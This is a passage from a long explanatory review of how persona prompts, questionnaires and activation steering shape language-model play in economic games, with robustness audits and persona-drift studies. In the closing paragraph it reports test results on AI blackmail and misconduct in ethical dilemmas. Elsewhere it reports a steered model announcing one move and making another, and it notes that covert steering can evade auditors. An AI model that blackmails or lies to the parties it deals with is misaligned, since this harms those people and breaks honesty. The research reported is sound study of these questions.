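With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, characters rated higher for strategic thinking tended to get better results, with a correlation of 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in another. With the direct method, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. Military experience showed the same pattern, while a reputation for taking risks made no clear difference with either method.

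In the first questionnaire run, the persona of a geopolitical strategist finished first and that of a young child who laughs at a street performer finished last. The rankings matched rated strategic thinking far from perfectly. For example, a person with a fear of throwing things away came fifth, just behind the retired CIA officer. The correlation was 0.49, so rated strategic thinking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings.

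The questionnaire also helped the other models, though less consistently. The table shows the average correlation between rated strategic thinking and results over all runs.

| Model setting the priorities | Questionnaire | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o's result could partly reflect two related models sharing the same stereotypes about who is strategic. But Llama 4 Maverick, which comes from a different company, did equally well with the questionnaire. The games also provide a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, because a player can't conquer the map just by matching a stereotype.

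But Licato and colleagues compare the personas only with one another, so their results don't show that a strategist persona plays better than the same model without a persona. The strategist may merely avoid the bad priorities that the toddler's answers produce.

### The rankings that repeated

The final rankings in the two questionnaire runs had a correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.52 for the two direct runs. If the questionnaire captures a character's strategic ability, the same characters should finish in similar positions each time. Licato and colleagues found the result counter-intuitive and left it for future work.

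The two findings are compatible. Some luck is involved in every run, because opponents and moves are partly random, and TrueSkill gives later games less influence. If two runs of the same players correlate at r, then the results of one run should correlate with any fixed feature of the players at no more than about √r, since the rest is luck. The limits are therefore:

- Questionnaire: √0.28 = 0.53, compared with observed correlations of 0.49 and 0.40.
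- Direct: √0.52 = 0.72, compared with observed correlations of 0.08 and 0.05.

Luck played a larger part with the questionnaire, but most of the lasting differences between characters were related to strategic thinking. The direct method produced more consistent differences in how well the characters played, but these had almost nothing to do with how strategic the characters were supposed to be. These results are rough, because with 50 players, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

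This suggests that the personas in the direct method probably did change the priorities, but not in a way that fitted the characters. They would then resemble the imaginary nurse and pilot, who play differently for reasons that their descriptions don't reveal. Licato and colleagues conclude instead that a persona prompt alone hardly changes the priorities. But if the characters had all set nearly the same priorities, their rankings would have been mostly luck and would not have repeated so well.

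The less capable models also had trouble with the questionnaire. Licato and colleagues checked whether opposite priorities received clearly different weights. For example, a character who strongly prefers to attack when it has more units than the defender shouldn't also strongly prefer to attack when it has fewer. With GPT-4o, the questionnaire separated 14 of the 15 pairs better than the direct method did. With the other three models, the direct method did better on 13 or 14 of the pairs. These models apparently gave less coherent questionnaire answers, for instance by agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, so that the points cancelled out.

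### Who turns the answer into a move?

The PERIL results seem to contradict the self-report experiments. Han and colleagues found that a persona's effect on questionnaire answers didn't carry over to behaviour, whereas in PERIL a questionnaire made the personas' play fit their descriptions.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the model itself had to connect its answers to its behaviour. Nothing forced a model that called itself agreeable to give way to a user, and mostly it did so no more than before. In PERIL, fixed code makes the connection. Once the genealogist has agreed with the statement about peripheral regions, the software favours quiet regions whether or not the model would have chosen them. The questionnaire method therefore only requires the model to describe its character consistently, which models are good at.

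The direct method is the better comparison with Han and colleagues' tasks, because it requires the model to work out what its character would do. Its results agree with theirs, as the strategic characters hardly won more often with GPT-4o. The task is also hard, because the model has to assign numbers to more than a dozen priorities for the attack phase alone, and it isn't obvious what weight a football player would give to attacking across a border between zones.

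The wording of the questionnaire probably helped too. The statement about peripheral regions is phrased like a personality item, but it is almost a description of how to play PERIL, so it resembles Kocielnik and colleagues' specific questions more than a Big Five item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". A researcher who converted Big Five scores into PERIL priorities would have to guess how a trait such as openness affects where a player places units.

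### A bridge that someone has to build

A developer could use the same method to make an agent act in line with its persona. The purchasing agent might answer "I would rather wait for a discount than buy today", and software could then set the highest price the agent may pay. A prudent answer would reliably lead to prudent purchases, but only for decisions the developer has written rules for. If a supplier unexpectedly offers an unusual contract, the agent's choice again depends on the model alone.

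The method also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the formula. Suppose an experimenter wants a future-oriented player for the apple game, where a player with a region to itself should hold back if its discount factor δ is at least 0.83 per step. A model fills in the CFC Scale, the experimenter converts its score (from 12 to 60) into δ, and a simple program harvests accordingly. Here are two equally simple conversions for 46 and 22, the scores worked out earlier for the CFC-Long and CFC-Short prompts:

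| Conversion | δ for a score of 46 | δ for a score of 22 | Who leaves apples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest | 0.85 | 0.60 | Only the future-oriented player |
| From 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest | 0.71 | 0.21 | Neither |

The model's answers are the same in both rows, so whether the future-oriented player shows restraint depends on the choice of conversion. To avoid an arbitrary choice, the experimenter could have people fill in the scale and play the apple game, then fit the conversion to their harvests, much as Manning and Horton fitted prompts to human choices.

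## How much depends on the wording and the model?

Formatting a persona prompt as a list instead of a paragraph can make one model switch from nearly always cooperating to mostly defecting, while hardly affecting another. An experiment with one persona text and one model is therefore weak evidence about the trait itself. Better evidence requires several wordings, several models and a game in which the trait shouldn't matter.

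### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. They presented the same strategic persona as prose, as a bullet list and as a table, and ran each condition 30 times. The model played some games against a fixed policy (always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit for tat) and others against a copy of itself with the same prompt.

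GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose when playing against a copy of itself. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives every comparison, with slightly different figures. The table shows the change in cooperation between copies, in percentage points.

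| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table | From list to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds as ten, and a player who defected only in the last would cooperate in only 90% of them. So GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in at least 82% of final rounds, even though the persona includes an instruction to look for weaknesses to exploit.

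With the list, it cooperated in only 23.0% of rounds, and its average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round, from almost 3 to about 1.5. The two figures together show how the games went wrong. If c is the cooperation rate and m is the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, the average payoff is

1 + 2c + m/2

The fall in c alone would lower the payoff by 1.50 points, so m rose by only about 5 percentage points. The list mostly led both copies to defect, and seldom led one to exploit the other. Mutual defection is a poor result for a persona whose goal is to maximise its long-term payoff.

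Results also varied a lot between games. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. Nearly all of that variation must come from games with the list, because play with the prose hardly varied. Some pairs with the list probably cooperated most of the time, so an experimenter who ran each layout only once could have concluded that the layout made no difference.

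### Is the content really the same?

Ye and colleagues treat the three texts as one persona in different formats. Their essentials are:

| | Prose | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are a strategic participant" | "Persona profile" | "Persona" and "Value" as column headings |
| Aim | Maximise long-term payoff | The same | The same, labelled "Goal" |
| Opponent | Study for exploitable patterns | The same | The same, labelled "Observation focus" |
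| Method | Adjust strategy to gain advantage | The same | The same, labelled "Strategy" |
| Competitiveness | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | The same as the list, labelled "Style" |

The prose and the list differ in wording as well as layout. The prose addresses the model as "you" and describes a participant, whereas the list contains only instructions. Being competitive is a condition attached to another instruction in the prose, but the list makes it a separate instruction and puts it last, just before the rules of the game. This could make competitiveness more prominent.

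The list and the table make a cleaner comparison because their instructions differ only in the labels. Cooperation still differed between them by 74 points in GPT-5.2 and 63 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. Perhaps the label "Style" made competitiveness seem like a manner instead of an aim, but no experiment has tested this. Gemini cooperated equally often with the list and the table and more often with the prose, so the wording may explain its result.

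All three texts mention the long term, so the persona is partly future-oriented. With the same aim, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time under one layout and 23% under another. These results don't establish that thinking about long-term payoffs makes the model either cooperative or selfish, in part because Ye and colleagues ran no baseline without a persona. An experimenter who had tried only one layout could have reported either conclusion.

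The way the software handles unreadable replies could also distort the comparison. If it can't read a model's reply after a second attempt, it records a defection, so a layout that caused more unreadable replies would look less cooperative. The software logs these failures, so anyone with the data can check how often they happened.

### Playing a fixed opponent or a copy

The order of the layouts changes when GPT-5.2 plays against a fixed policy. Against the opponent that always cooperates, Ye and colleagues found that the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than the prose persona. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so a player who cooperates in a share c of rounds earns

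3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c

The table persona's lead of 2.00 points over the prose persona requires a difference of 1 in the cooperation rate c, so the prose persona must have cooperated in every round and the table persona in none. The table persona also earned 1.46 points more than the list persona, which must therefore have cooperated in 73% of rounds.

The table made GPT-5.2 exploit a defenceless opponent but cooperate with a copy of itself in 97% of rounds. This may be because one prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed policy, while the other describes it as another model with the same kind of prompt. As described earlier, models can cooperate more when they learn that the other player resembles them.

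The next table shows the gap between two layouts in each setting, in percentage points. For the four fixed policies, it shows the average absolute gap.

| Model | Prose and list: fixed policies | Prose and list: copy | Prose and table: fixed policies | Prose and table: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
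| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.2's results with prose and table differ by 59 points against fixed policies, but an experimenter who tested it only against its copy would conclude that the two formats are interchangeable. Testing DeepSeek only against its copy would also understate the gap between prose and list, which is 1 point against the copy and 10 points against fixed policies.

When a model plays a copy of itself, a small difference can grow because each player reacts to the other. Suppose a layout makes each copy defect in the first round 20% of the time, and neither copy ever cooperates again after a defection. The chance that at least one copy defects in the first round, ending cooperation for the rest of the game, is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the same tendency would reduce cooperation much less, because the opponent would never retaliate.

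### Rewording the game

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and changed the description of the game. A moralised version described the choice as one between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. When models played copies of themselves, this wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with standard game-theory instructions, but raised DeepSeek's by only 2.2 points and Claude's by 0.8. Gemini's cooperation fell by 9 points, though this change was not statistically significant.

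Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so its rate under the standard instructions can't have been above 80.7%. With the same persona, it had cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the layout experiment, where the prompt asked for "a reasonable action" instead of setting the goal of maximising total points. That difference in wording, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure, may have changed cooperation by 17 points or more, nearly as much as the moral language did.

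A third description presented the game as a choice about risk and called cooperation the safer option. This is wrong for these payoffs, since a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. The description therefore added misleading information as well as changing the framing, though its effects were mostly small.

The format of the game's history mattered less. The researchers showed past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest gap between any two formats was 6.2 points in GPT-5.2, 2.7 in Claude and 1.0 in DeepSeek. Gemini's largest gap was 13.8 points, but it was not statistically significant.

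Other researchers have found both larger and smaller effects of rewording. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports that cooperation rose from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40 when the researchers changed both the wording and the position of the prompt's description of repetition, so either could be the cause. In one-shot games, rewording changed GPT-4.1's choices by an average of less than 1 percentage point. Wording is a particular concern for future-oriented personas, because patience can only matter in a repeated game, and its effect depends on how the model interprets the sentences about repetition.

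In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in a public goods game and 94.0% when the prompt presented the game as a community project. The researchers ran the second version only once.

Changing the wording sometimes alters the size of an effect but not its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared three ways of telling Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Gemma model that they were native speakers of a language. The main changes in the models' written advice had the same direction with every wording, but their size and statistical significance varied. The task involved no payoffs, so the result shows that a persona's effect can persist when the prompt is paraphrased, but not that this holds for decisions in games.

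*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports that the story around a task can trigger habits tied to a particular domain, which override the persona's instructions. A patient persona that works in a fishing game might therefore fail in a trading game with the same payoffs.

### How much checking does a claim need?

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a scheme for organising such checks. It separates changes to the simulated situation, such as a different model, a longer memory or a larger population, from changes to how the prompt presents the same situation, such as layout, the order of instructions, synonyms, the format of the history and the order of turns.

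Their audit has five steps. Researchers state their claim, list the changes that could affect it and decide which of these ought to matter. Before seeing any results, they fix the alternatives, the number of runs and how much change the claim can tolerate. They then report the effects and limit the claim to what survived. The verdict is one of four:

- Robust: the claim holds under every change tested.
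- Scope-limited: it holds only under some meaningful conditions, such as certain kinds of social network.
- Implementation-sensitive: it depends on choices that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points.
- Inconclusive: the tests were too few or too imprecise.

Whether GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the ten-round game depends on how the experiment is implemented. Ye and colleagues call for more checks on claims about why something happens than on exploratory ideas, and for the most checks on claims meant to guide policy.

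Critics could object that every empirical method is sensitive to its details. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have standard ways of handling this sensitivity, such as cross-validation in machine learning, and that language-model simulations need their own.

A more fundamental objection is that language models aren't people, so even a stable result is no evidence about human behaviour, and simulations should only be used to generate hypotheses. One reply is that researchers already use simulations to test policies, and that claims which pass an audit deserve more weight, even if they remain weaker than evidence from people. Much of the objection still holds, since a model could be consistently unlike a person. It matters less when the claim is about the models themselves, as when a company chooses a persona for its purchasing agent.

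The remaining objection is that this testing is expensive. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers test the factors most likely to affect their claim and state what they left untested. But it can be hard to know in advance which factors those are. In another of their simulations, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. In the first paper, giving GPT-5.2 agents a longer feed made them interact more with like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, activity had a significant effect but feed length did not. The two papers used different statistical methods, but the reversal is still a reason not to trust small effects or null results from a single audit.

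### Does the persona fade?

A persona's effect could also wear off after the first rounds of a game. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven newer models over more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character, while others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each.

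The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but more in those about ordinary tasks. The models' personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model without a persona. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a model with a persona from the same model without one. Larger models lost less of the character, but none kept it fully. A game is more like a series of tasks than an interview, so a persona may be especially likely to fade in a long game.

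Newer models also drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest exchange for signs of ADHD on a scale from 0 to 54.

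| Treatment during the conversation | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona repeated, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction whenever the rating had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

For the specific corrections, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences on what to express more or less. That model was given the same 18 items that the judges used, which gave this method an advantage. The timing of a message mattered less than its content, and sending the reminder or the full persona only when the rating had drifted worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

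Some of the decline may not be drift, because the judges saw only the latest four turns, and a real student who has already described losing their homework has no reason to mention it again. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked, even as they showed it less in free conversation. A questionnaire given mid-game could therefore miss the change.

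Persona drift also depends on the topic. Lu and colleagues found that the default Assistant persona stayed largely intact in conversations about coding and writing but weakened in those about therapy and philosophy.

The record of past moves can also counteract a persona. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received either another agent's persona or its accumulated memories. Each moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and the memories had a slightly larger effect.

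None of these experiments measured whether a persona's effect on moves with payoffs fades as a game goes on. One way to test this would be to give the model the same scripted history with and without the persona and compare its next moves. If the difference shrinks as the history grows from 2 rounds to 40, the persona is losing influence. Comparing early rounds with late ones isn't enough, because the record of moves changes too.

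### A protocol for testing a prompted trait

Suppose that an experimenter wants to know whether a prompt makes models future-oriented. The apple game from earlier is suitable, because a patient player leaves apples to regrow. The test could work as follows:

1. Write the trait in three paraphrases, each as prose and as a list, and keep the sentences within each pair identical. This gives six texts.
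2. Write six matching texts for the opposite trait, a person who cares only about immediate results.
3. Write six neutral texts of the same length and layout, and also run the game without any persona. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* shows why the neutral texts are needed. In one condition, every persona tested reversed the model's choice, but without a neutral text the researchers couldn't separate the persona's content from the effect of adding text.
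4. Add a game in which the trait should make no difference. Here, it could be the version of the apple game described earlier in which leaving apples brings no benefit. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would also do.
5. Run everything on at least four models from different developers, against both a scripted player and a copy.
6. Decide in advance how large an effect would count and in how many of the texts it has to appear.

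Testing the 19 versions of the prompt on two games and four models, with 30 runs per condition, takes 19 × 2 × 4 × 30 = 4,560 runs for each type of opponent. The story of the game can also vary. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prepared 40 alternative versions of each game, most of them written by ChatGPT, without changing the payoffs.

If the budget is limited, it is better to add texts than runs. Let W be the number of texts, R the number of runs for each, σ_w the standard deviation of the effect between texts and σ_r the standard deviation between runs. The standard error of the average effect is then

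√(σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W × R))

With a standard deviation of 20 points between texts (σ_w) and 30 points between runs of the same text (σ_r), 180 runs of a single text give a standard error of about 20 points. Spreading the same 180 runs over six texts reduces it to 8.5. More runs of one text give a more precise estimate of that text's effect, but they don't show whether another text would have the same effect.

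The experimenter can then compare the results with these patterns:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Future-oriented texts increase restraint only where apples need it, and the opposite texts reduce it | The model takes later apples more into account |
| Restraint rises in both games | The model associates future orientation with taking little |
| Future-oriented, opposite and neutral texts all have the same effect | The added text matters, whatever trait it describes |
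| The effect appears in only one paraphrase or layout | The result belongs to that text and not to the trait |
| The effect appears in only some models | The claim holds only for those models |

A company that uses a single model can leave out the others, but it should repeat the test whenever the developer replaces that model.

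## What does a persona prompt change inside the model?

A persona prompt shifts a model's internal calculations in a direction that researchers can measure. Researchers can also make a model more generous or more patient without a persona prompt, by shifting its calculations in that direction themselves. But this method is imprecise, and in the apple game it can make agents so restrained that they leave apples they could safely pick.

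### From contrasting texts to a vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and passes them to the next layer. A persona prompt can influence a move in a game only by changing these activations. Activation steering changes them directly while the model runs. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

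To find out which change corresponds to a trait, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the trait and compare the activations. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. It answered 50 moral dilemmas, on matters such as charity and helping coworkers, under five altruistic instructions and five self-interested ones. Another model rated how altruistic each answer was, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored less. The altruism vector is the average difference between the two kinds of answer:

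x = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the activation for the altruistic answer in pair i, Nᵢ is the activation for the self-interested one, and n is the number of pairs. During a game, the software replaces each activation a at one layer with

ã = a + βx

where β sets the strength. A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, a negative β pushes it away, and at 0 nothing changes. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28.

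Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (5, 2) for altruistic answers and (1, 4) for self-interested ones, the vector is the difference, (4, −2). With β = 0.5, adding half the vector to an activation of (2, 3) gives (4, 2).

The vector can also measure a trait. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives a score for how far the activation lies in the altruistic direction. In the example, steering raises the score from 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 to 4 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 12.

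### Altruistic and selfish prompts

Sun and Zhang calculated this score while Qwen played six games, including the dictator game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instructions to be altruistic raised the score, but instructions to be self-interested left it about the same as with no instructions.

They suggest that Qwen may already be selfish by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. The self-interested instructions were also mild. One told the model to suggest helping others only when this requires little sacrifice or brings something in return, which is much milder than "you are selfish".

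Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found the reverse pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's choices, with the generous prompt changing little. In a dictator game, the model gave away 49.1% of its money when prompted as "a generous decision maker", 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker", and 46.4% with neither word in the prompt.

The contrast probably comes from the two models' different baselines, much like the ceiling effects described earlier. Without a persona, Qwen gave $15 out of $100, while Llama gave nearly half.

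### Moving one word's effect by hand

A difference in activations can accompany a choice without causing it, so Zhang and colleagues tested for a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. From more than 8 million features, they picked the 2,048 that differed most, and most consistently, between the generous and selfish prompts. They then gave the model the generous prompt but set some of these features to their values under the selfish one.

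Doing this to a tiny part of the model, 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks, cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. That is more than a third of the 27-point gap that the word "selfish" created between the two prompts. Doing it to a similar number of features that are relatively active in simpler tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, cut giving by only 1 point.

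It is less clear that these features represent generosity, since some of them make the model more likely to output tokens such as "split" and "50", and others make "zero" more likely. Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a steering vector and tried it in other games. In the trust game, a player sends money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. Without steering, the model sent 16.4% of its money. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%.

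In the ultimatum game, however, steering the model towards generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept. A generous person would presumably accept less. The vector may therefore represent equal shares more than kindness. Zhang and colleagues found that the vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't raise every number the model gives. But none of the puzzles involves dividing money, so the results fit either kindness or a preference for equal shares.

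### Steering towards altruism and forgiveness

With Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, Qwen's average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to as much as $55 (at β = 3), which is more than an equal split. The word "kind" also went from almost never appearing in Qwen's explanations to appearing about once per answer.

Steering away from altruism worked much less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but below that the model offered more in the dictator and ultimatum games. This fits the idea that selfishness isn't simply the opposite of altruism, though strong steering also disrupts the model in general. At extreme values, Qwen's choices sometimes didn't match its stated reasons, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

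Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way. With stronger steering, a second model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money in trust games with a partner who had previously returned nothing. It wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties or pointed out what it could gain by investing. Steering also made its choices less forgiving in a game about paying to punish someone and in one about choosing a partner.

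The gap between what a model says and what it does can therefore appear with vectors as well as with persona prompts. This may be partly because researchers built the forgiveness vector from written answers to dilemmas, chosen by how forgiving they sounded, and did not select for forgiving moves. They built the altruism vector the same way, yet it did change how much money the model gave, so researchers have to test each trait to find out whether its vector affects moves.

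Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's expectations of others. These vectors changed its predictions of a partner's generosity more than the vector for its own altruism did. A persona prompt could raise cooperation by changing either the model's own altruism or its expectations of the other player, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

### Steering towards the future

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) built a vector for future orientation from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, for instance, one answer was about what the team can deliver in 30 days and the other was about the position it wants in ten years. They then asked Qwen3-32B whether a user should take one sum of money now or another later.

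| Steering at layer 40 | Later sum chosen | How many times larger the later sum had to be |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term (−128) | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Towards the long term (+128) | 80.4% | 1.12 |

The last column is an average over waits from one hour to ten years. A random vector of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction, so the shift did not come merely from disturbing the model. The disturbance was still large, since a strength of 128 is 36% to 63% of the typical activation size across the layers tested.

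The vector may represent more than patience. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention. When they tested the vector on travel planning, moderate steering towards the long term improved the plans, but the strongest steering made them worse.

In the much smaller Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that different layers were best for detecting the trait and for changing it. They could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy from the activations at layer 26. But steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by up to 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. So detecting a trait in a layer's activations doesn't guarantee that changing them there will change the model's choice.

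### Apples that nobody picks

Nguyen and colleagues also turned the CFC statements from their persona prompts into a vector. They paired the five long-term statements in all 10 possible ways and the seven short-term ones in all 21, then added an instruction to follow the trait and various endings to each pair. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and extracted the main direction in which the long-term and short-term activations differed. During play, their CFC-Excitor module adds this vector, multiplied by α, at layers 20 to 60. The agent's prompt contains the goal and the practical guidance but none of the statements.

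Nguyen and colleagues had to find usable values of the strength α by trial. These ran from −0.6 to 0.4 for Llama-3.1-70B and from −5 to just under 5 for Qwen-2.5-72B, so a strength of 1 is too high for Llama but mild for Qwen. Outside these ranges, the agents could produce text unrelated to the game.

In both models, a higher α made the apples last longer, but the rewards didn't keep rising. When α was above 0.1, the Llama agents left apples unpicked even when picking was safe.

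At higher strengths, the vector seems to make the model take less whether or not that helps later, and the persona prompts might do the same. More patience can't explain this. In a full region, for example, even a perfectly patient player would pick, because no more apples can grow there and waiting gains nothing.

The texts used to build the vector matter too. In the fish, pasture and pollution scenarios, Nguyen and colleagues compared the vector built from the full scale with one built from a single pair of plain sentences, one about preferring long-term benefits and the other about preferring short-term benefits.

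| Scenario | Total harvest: full scale | Total harvest: one sentence | Rounds until depletion: full scale | Rounds until depletion: one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

The full scale did far better in all three. But Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether they adjusted the strength separately for each vector, so the plain sentence may have done worse partly because its vector was applied too weakly or too strongly.

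### Agreeable prisoners

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* applied steering to the Big Five personality traits. The researchers built the steering vectors from prompts that set a trait to 100% or 0%, then had Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were years in prison: 1 each if both players cooperated, 3 each if both defected, and 5 for a player who cooperated alone while the other went free. The table shows median rates.

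| Behaviour | Without steering | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a player who always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates once a player who defected cooperates again | 0% | 75% |
| Defects in response to a defection | 100% | 25% |
| Announces one move and makes the other (altruistic opponent) | 70% | 0% |

Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than the baseline, close to the maximum reduction of 67%, which comes from switching from constant defection to constant cooperation. But agreeable and conscientious players also did worst relative to their opponents, who served fewer years.

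Steering towards conscientiousness cut the rate of lying to an altruistic opponent from 70% to 10%, while prompts about conscientiousness made little difference to cooperation in Sakai and colleagues' experiments. The models and the descriptions of the trait also differed, so this comparison doesn't show that steering is stronger than prompting.

Steering can produce talk about the long run without sound reasoning about it, as one sample answer shows. The conscientious model's answer was to keep cooperating even with a player who always defects, because this was best "in the long run". With these payoffs, cooperating would mean serving 5 years in every round instead of the 3 for defecting, so the plan looks worse the more weight a player puts on later rounds.

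### Prompting or steering?

| | Persona prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Words such as "a bit" or "extremely" | A number, whose usable range differs between models |
| Access | Any model that accepts text | Only models whose activations the user can change |
| Side effects | The added text can change choices whatever trait it describes | Too much strength causes incoherent or irrelevant answers |
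| Reliability | Depends on wording and layout, and can fade | Depends on the contrasting texts, the layer and the strength |

Most companies can't choose steering over prompting, because the ordinary interfaces to Claude and GPT let them write a system prompt but not add a steering vector. All the steering results here come from open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the strongest models.

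There is little evidence on whether prompting or steering changes decisions more. Neither Mráz and Shenk nor the Big Five study reports results for prompts alone. Nguyen and colleagues used both methods, and in the fish, pasture and pollution scenarios both kinds of agent did better than self-interested ones.

In long games, a steered trait might fade less than a prompted one, because the software can add the vector again for every new token, while a prompt stays at the start of a growing conversation. None of these experiments tested this.

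Steering is also harder for an auditor to notice than a prompt, because the vector does not appear in the text that the agent receives. Mráz and Shenk warn that someone could use steering to push a model towards decisions that conflict with users' values.

### Training the disposition in

A developer can also train a disposition into the model's parameters, so that it needs neither a prompt nor a vector. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this for ethical conduct in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had a Claude model respond to ethical dilemmas under an extra system prompt about matters such as openness and respect for rules, then removed that prompt and trained the model on the responses. Misconduct in similar test dilemmas fell from 22% to about 3%, but only to 15% when the training responses were well-behaved ones written without the extra prompt. Training on 3 million tokens of the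 model advising users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it improved conduct more in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. None of these tests was a game with payoffs. A persona prompt might also weaken a trained disposition, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
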